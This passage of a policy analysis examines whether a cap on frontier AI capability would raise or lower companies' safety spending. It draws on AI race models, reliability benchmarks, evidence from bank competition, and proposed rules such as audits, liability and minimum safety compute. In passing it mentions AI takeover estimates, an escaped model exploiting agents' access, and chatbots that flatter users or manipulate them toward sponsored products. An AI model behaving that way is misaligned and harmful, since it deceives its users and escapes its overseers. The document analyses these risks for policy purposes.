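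OpenAI's expansion of Dots points to cost instead. Sam Altman told Ortiz that the first release was small partly because the agents used so much computing power. A month before the wider release, the head of ChatGPT's consumer business said that expanding access would require a breakthrough in efficiency, according to Forlini. OpenAI then began sending many of the agents' tasks to models that were cheaper to run than GPT-6 Astra, its strongest model at the time. OpenAI says a newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, does harder everyday tasks, such as booking classes and ordering groceries, for about a seventh of Astra's cost.

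If everyday tasks don't need the strongest model, companies could keep making agents cheaper and connecting them to more services even if capability were capped at its late-2026 level. However, OpenAI attributes the expansion to better capability as well as efficiency, and companies often make cheap models by training them on the outputs of stronger ones.

Muse's rapid growth also suggests that people will adopt an agent from a company that doesn't have the best model, if the agent is easy to get and works with their apps. But many of the 10 million accounts may belong to people who tried it only once. Two weeks after the launch, PYMNTS was still asking whether people trusted Muse and whether anyone would pay for it.

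A cap near today's level would probably speed up the spread of agents for shopping, email and scheduling, because companies could still make them cheaper and connect them to more accounts. It would more likely slow their use for long, complicated jobs, where small error rates add up over many steps. Companies could test this with existing data by measuring whether users turn on automatic approval more often after a better model arrives or after a price cut.

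## Whether firms would spend more or less on safety, and which rules could change that

A cap would free money, staff and time that companies now put into the capability race. They would probably spend some of it on safety if the race to be first is why they neglect safety today, and if somebody rewards them for safer products. They would spend less on safety if a price war left them with thin margins and little future profit to protect. Both arguments can be right, because companies do several kinds of safety work and customers pay for only some of them.

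### A weaker race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a less capable team can overtake a more capable one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the teams' enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

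Suppose none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *εse*/*μ* on average. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

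*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. A higher *μ* means more safety, because skill then counts for more than risk-taking.

The table gives the chance of disaster when enmity is at its maximum of 1, so that losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

| What each team knows | *μ* = 2, two teams | *μ* = 2, five teams | *μ* = 10, two teams | *μ* = 10, five teams |
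|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk, and so does information about capabilities. When capabilities are public, the leader takes only the precautions that its lead allows, so it takes few when a rival is close. Extra teams can lower the risk in one case, when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

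In this model, a cap that stops every team before the finish removes the prize for winning the race, so teams no longer have a reason to skimp on safety. But the teams have no customers, so the model can't show what companies would do with the effort they save.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modeled a similar race between three companies. Each gives half its compute to capability research and 5% to safety. They go from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan took these figures from an AI Futures Project scenario and set the reward for winning high enough to make companies race at that speed. The model therefore assumes the race and compares ways of slowing it.

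| Situation | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 | 75% |
| Common limit on research, adding at most 12 months | 30 | 47% |
| No reward for arriving first | 55 | 12% |
| Common limit on research, as long as suits the companies jointly | 69 | 6% |

Removing the reward for being first achieves 91% of what the longest common limit would, but only 39% if each company already bears the full danger that its own research creates. An American cap that had to end within about a year would be closer to the 47% case than to the 6% case. If only one company held back, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 57%, because its rivals would slow down only a little.

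More recent models also reach a different conclusion about the effect of information. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible whenever the leading model is ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is high enough, they may slow down without government intervention to protect their future profits. In between, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new models for a while, because a company that secretly speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) likewise finds that companies push the frontier further when they learn about each other more slowly.

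In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level only once, so learning that a rival is close can only lead it to cut safety. Companies that can keep adjusting their safety levels can also respond when they learn that a rival has slowed down, so public test results would probably help them keep to a cap.

### More time and better reliability

A cap would also give researchers more time to study existing models. In Gan's model, a year of safety research removes about 64% of the danger at every later level of capability. Nobody has measured that figure. Gan chose it to match the AI Futures Project's guess about how much careful regulation could reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project thinks extra time is more useful later, when more capable models can help with safety research, so a cap at today's level would add time when it is less useful.

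Companies would have a commercial reason to use some of it on reliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five models got 96 to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each.

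Small differences in ordinary accuracy become large ones when every answer has to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure. The test makes models look worse than they would on ordinary simple questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed. People got 91% of their answers right.

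A cap might hardly restrict improvements in reliability. GPT-6.2 Astra beat the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol by half a point on a single try but by 5.5 points when every answer had to be right. The two models would look almost the same under a ceiling based on single-try scores, but a customer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised would notice the difference. Letting Claude Sonnet 5.5 reason for longer raised its score on the stricter measure from 35% to 68%, and a company with spare chips could easily sell that extra reasoning.

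Longer reasoning helps much less with vision. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score by 42 points on maths and symbol puzzles but by only 3 on pictures. Misread images account for nearly three-quarters of wrong answers. Companies may need better models to fix these errors, and a tight cap could hinder that.

Competition can push businesses to fix everyday AI errors. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models several firms that buy access to the same AI model, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. Each firm pays for its own chatbot's mistakes, for example when it gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. A firm with fewer mistakes has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, so competing firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The company that supplies the AI model may spend too little on safety,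 because its customers keep part of the benefit. Tsoy does not model catastrophes.

A more reliable model can also be more harmful to people who aren't its customers. One that follows a fraudster's instructions correctly every time does more harm than one that sometimes fails, and few customers would pay extra to prevent that.

### Less profit to protect

A cap could reduce safety spending by starting a price war between companies with equally capable models. A safeguard that a profitable company can easily afford may push a low-margin company into a loss, as in the earlier example of monitoring. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies already have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

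A company that expects little future profit also has less to lose from an accident. Suppose that releasing an agent without a month of testing earns a company 10 but carries a 5% chance of an accident that puts it out of business. If the company expects future profits of 600, its expected loss from skipping the tests is 30, so it does them. If it expects only 100, the expected loss is 5, so it skips them, as it would for any future profits below 200.

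Economists have studied this effect most closely in banking. A bank that fails loses its *charter value*, which is what its future business is worth beyond the assets on its books. Deposit insurance makes risk more tempting, because the insurer repays the depositors if a gamble fails. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested whether growing competition had lowered American banks' charter values, leading them to hold riskier assets and less capital. He found that charter values fell in the 1960s and 1970s as measures of risk rose.

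Later evidence is much less clear. In *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, Havránek and Žigraiová collected 598 estimates from 31 studies and found that the results depended systematically on how researchers defined competition and stability, and on their data and statistical methods. Across countries, competition seems to increase banks' risk-taking most where deposit insurance is generous, where rules restrict what banks may do, and where banks are similar to one another.

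A cap would restrict what AI companies may do and make them more alike, so two of those three conditions would apply. AI companies have no deposit insurance, but a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth, so other people would still bear part of the cost of a very large accident. The evidence from airlines supports the argument less strongly. Less profitable airlines had more accidents, but flying got safer after airlines began competing on price, under a strong safety regulator.

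A cap also might not reduce future profits at all. In the earlier contest between two equal companies, a cap raised both companies' profits. And a company that expects the cap to end still has the larger future market to lose.

Companies would probably spend more on the kinds of reliability that customers notice. Spending to protect people other than their customers would depend more on rules, because competition gives companies little reason for it and a price war would leave less money for it.

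### Comparing the harms

The harms most likely to grow under a cap are manipulation, emotional dependence, scams and mistakes by AI agents. Many of these are at least partly reversible. A shop can refund a purchase, for example, and a company can withdraw a flattering chatbot. But some can't be undone, including deaths linked to chatbots and the theft of private data. Many of these harms are also frequent, so regulators can count them to see whether a rule is working.

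A cap targets harms that may be very rare but permanent, such as losing control of an AI system. Gan lists estimates ranging from medians of 5 to 10% in surveys of AI researchers to a forecasting group's 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100. These estimates are of the total danger, but judging a cap requires knowing how much it would change that danger, which is harder to estimate.

The following example uses invented numbers. A two-year cap causes an extra $100 of harm a year to each of 200 million people, or $40 billion in total. People also go without better models that would have been worth $300 billion a year, or $600 billion in total. A catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. The table is in billions of dollars.

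| How much the cap lowers the chance of catastrophe | Expected loss avoided | After subtracting displaced harm | After also subtracting lost benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 1,000 | 960 | 360 |
| 0.1 points | 100 | 60 | −540 |
| 0.01 points | 10 | −30 | −630 |

The result here depends mainly on how much the cap changes the chance of catastrophe. If the displaced harm were ten times as large, the cap in the first row would break even. If the cap lowered the chance of catastrophe by only a tenth as much, it would do $540 billion more harm than good. The result would be the same if a catastrophe cost $10 trillion, because only the product of the cost and the change in probability matters.

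On these numbers, displaced harm alone justifies rejecting a cap only if the cap lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than 0.04 percentage points. Lost benefits raise that threshold to 0.64 points. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than losing a year's output would accept a cap that lowers the risk by much less.

The two kinds of harm can also be linked through the access companies give agents. An agent with access to a company's payments and servers can make small mistakes every week, and the same access would help a model that had escaped its developers' control. If a cap led companies to give agents more access, it could increase the damage from the rare failures it was meant to prevent.

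### Rules that could accompany a cap

Governments could reduce the displaced harm with other rules. The table compares six of them, with their legal status in early December 2026.

| Rule | Competition it addresses | Main cost | Likely side effect | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute for published safety research | Price cuts that squeeze out safety work | Compute that could have earned revenue | Companies keep their best methods out of the research | Proposal only |
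| Outside auditors | Hidden savings on testing and monitoring | Staff time and the risk of leaks | Companies lobby the auditors | Voluntary; Congress has bills before it |
| Limits on agents' permissions | Convenience and access to accounts | More interruptions | Users approve requests without reading them | Mostly companies' own rules |
| Liability for harm | Careless agents and harmful chatbots | Lawsuits and insurance | Companies withdraw some useful services | Existing injury law, plus a right to sue under California's companion law |
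| Portability of users' data | Lock-in | Engineering and security work | Thinner margins | Privacy laws cover some personal data |
| Duties on manipulation and advertising | Persuasion and attachment | Lost advertising revenue | Blander, more cautious answers | Laws against deception; companion laws in two states |

Requiring every company to spend a minimum amount of compute on safety research would protect that research from a price war, because all of them would bear the cost. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies either publish the code and results from this compute, with some exceptions, or donate the compute to safety nonprofits. With publication, the regulator wouldn't have to separate safety research from capability research, which often overlap, because a company that used the compute to improve its models would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its rivals.

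But a company that has to publish its code may not want to run safety experiments on its newest methods, and leaving those methods out would make the results less useful. So the group suggests starting at about 5% and raising the minimum to perhaps 25% once the details work. Auditors could approve further exceptions, as long as companies still published anything that improved capability.

Gan's model suggests that such a minimum would work far better alongside a cap. If every company spent 25% of its compute on safety but could still race, the companies would also put more into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. With a common limit on capability research as well, it would fall to 4%. (Customers' use of the models has no value to companies in this model, so the first figure probably exaggerates how much they would speed up.)

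Companies could also do some safety work together, such as testing each other's models, reporting accidents to each other and sharing compute for safety research (Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). A cap should make companies more willing to share, since a rival could not use what it learned to sell a more capable model. Felstead thinks fear of antitrust action may still deter them, even from lawful collaboration, and recommends clearer guidance or legal protection.

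Auditors can look for dangers that customers can't see. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties, doesn't limit speed and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. The SAFE draft before Congress would go further by putting government evaluators inside the companies.

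The AI Futures Project warns that a government could also use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes, which would be harder with a fixed compute share. It thinks assessors would look mainly at near-term risk, so companies would still have little reason to do long-term safety research.

Limits on permissions can reduce harm without improving the model. In the earlier example, an agent that could make payments exposed its user to an expected loss of about $73 a year from attacks. If a $100 spending limit cut the cost of each attack from $1,000 to $150, the expected loss would fall to about $11 a year. The user would have to approve larger purchases, and people who get too many approval requests tend to stop reading them. Limiting how much an agent can do before anyone checks may therefore protect users better than requiring approval for every action.

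Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm in whatever way is cheapest. It works best when victims can identify the cause and the company can pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $1 billion because it can't lose more than it is worth, so it has a tenth of the incentive it should have. Compulsory insurance could help with accidents that insurers can afford to cover, but not with a catastrophe.

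In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard always increases safety spending, but a demanding standard also cuts profits and could slow adoption or drive the AI supplier out of the market. The supplier's exit would be a serious drawback if a less careful company replaced a careful one.

Portability would let users leave an unsafe agent without losing everything it has learned about them. EU privacy law already lets people take the data they have provided to another service, but that may not cover what an agent has inferred about them. Easier switching would also reduce future profits, which on Keeley's argument would weaken companies' reasons to be careful. Governments that require portability under a cap would therefore have a greater need for audits or liability.

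Rules on manipulation need to cover the model's behavior, because labels and a warning did little in the book-buying experiment to counter a chatbot that argued for sponsored products. A law could prohibit paid placement inside a chatbot's recommendations and still allow separate adverts. It could also require companies to test for sycophancy before releasing an update. US law against deceptive sales practices does not clearly cover paid placement in recommendations, while the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative systems that cause significant harm.

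### Whether regulators would have to chase every new feature

Each of these rules could shift competition to another feature. If a law limited warm personalities, companies might compete through exclusive content or rewards for daily use. The Civil Aeronautics Board had this problem with airline service after it fixed fares. AI products change much faster than airline seats, so a regulator that wrote a rule for each feature would always be behind.

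Governments can regulate the harm instead. A ban on deceptive sales practices applies whether the deception comes from a search result, a chatbot or an agent, and liability for a stolen payment doesn't depend on how the agent connected to the bank. The Board had little choice but to regulate service too, because the fares it set caused the wasteful competition, but an AI regulator would not need to object to harmless competition on speed or price.

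Rules that penalize harm usually apply only after someone has suffered it, and only if the cause is clear enough for a court. It would be hard to prove, for example, that a chatbot made someone lonelier, and acting after a catastrophe would be too late. Governments would probably still need a few rules that apply in advance, such as spending limits for agents and tests before release, but could leave most other features to general law.

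### When the cap is lifted

A cap may also create problems after it ends. While it lasts, companies can buy more chips, find better algorithms and perhaps keep stronger models unreleased. The AI Futures Project calls the unused compute "dry tinder" and warns of a surge in capability once the cap is lifted.

Gan's equations give an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose companies pause capability research for 12 months at the start of the takeoff period but continue their safety research. If their stock of chips stayed the same, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 40%. But if their compute kept doubling every six months, they would resume with four times as much, and their research would go twice as fast. They would finish about 11 months after the pause instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 52%, so the pause would lose about a third of its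 benefit.

A cap that lets followers catch up also narrows the leader's lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between teams, so two companies that came out of the cap exactly level would take no precautions. That is an extreme result from a very simple model.

But safety research also accumulates during a cap. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, fast progress is harmless as long as capability stays behind safety. Suppose the best model is ahead of safety research by six months of full-speed capability work, and safety research advances at a third of that speed. An 18-month pause would let safety research catch up. If the government lifted the cap after 12 months, a two-month gap would remain, and companies would resume from a safer position than before the cap. This assumes safety research can progress steadily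 without more capable models to study.

Chips in use by customers are also harder to divert than idle ones. A company that moved half of them to training would have to break contracts or turn away users, whom rivals would welcome. This would slow a surge in training most if the rules required companies to serve outside customers, and least if they banned only the release of stronger models and let companies train them in private.

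A government could reduce the danger by raising the ceiling in small steps while keeping the auditors and the minimum for safety research in place. Each step would let researchers study slightly stronger models before the next. Companies would lobby over the size and date of every step, and they would have a good argument for taking the steps faster if a foreign rival were catching up.
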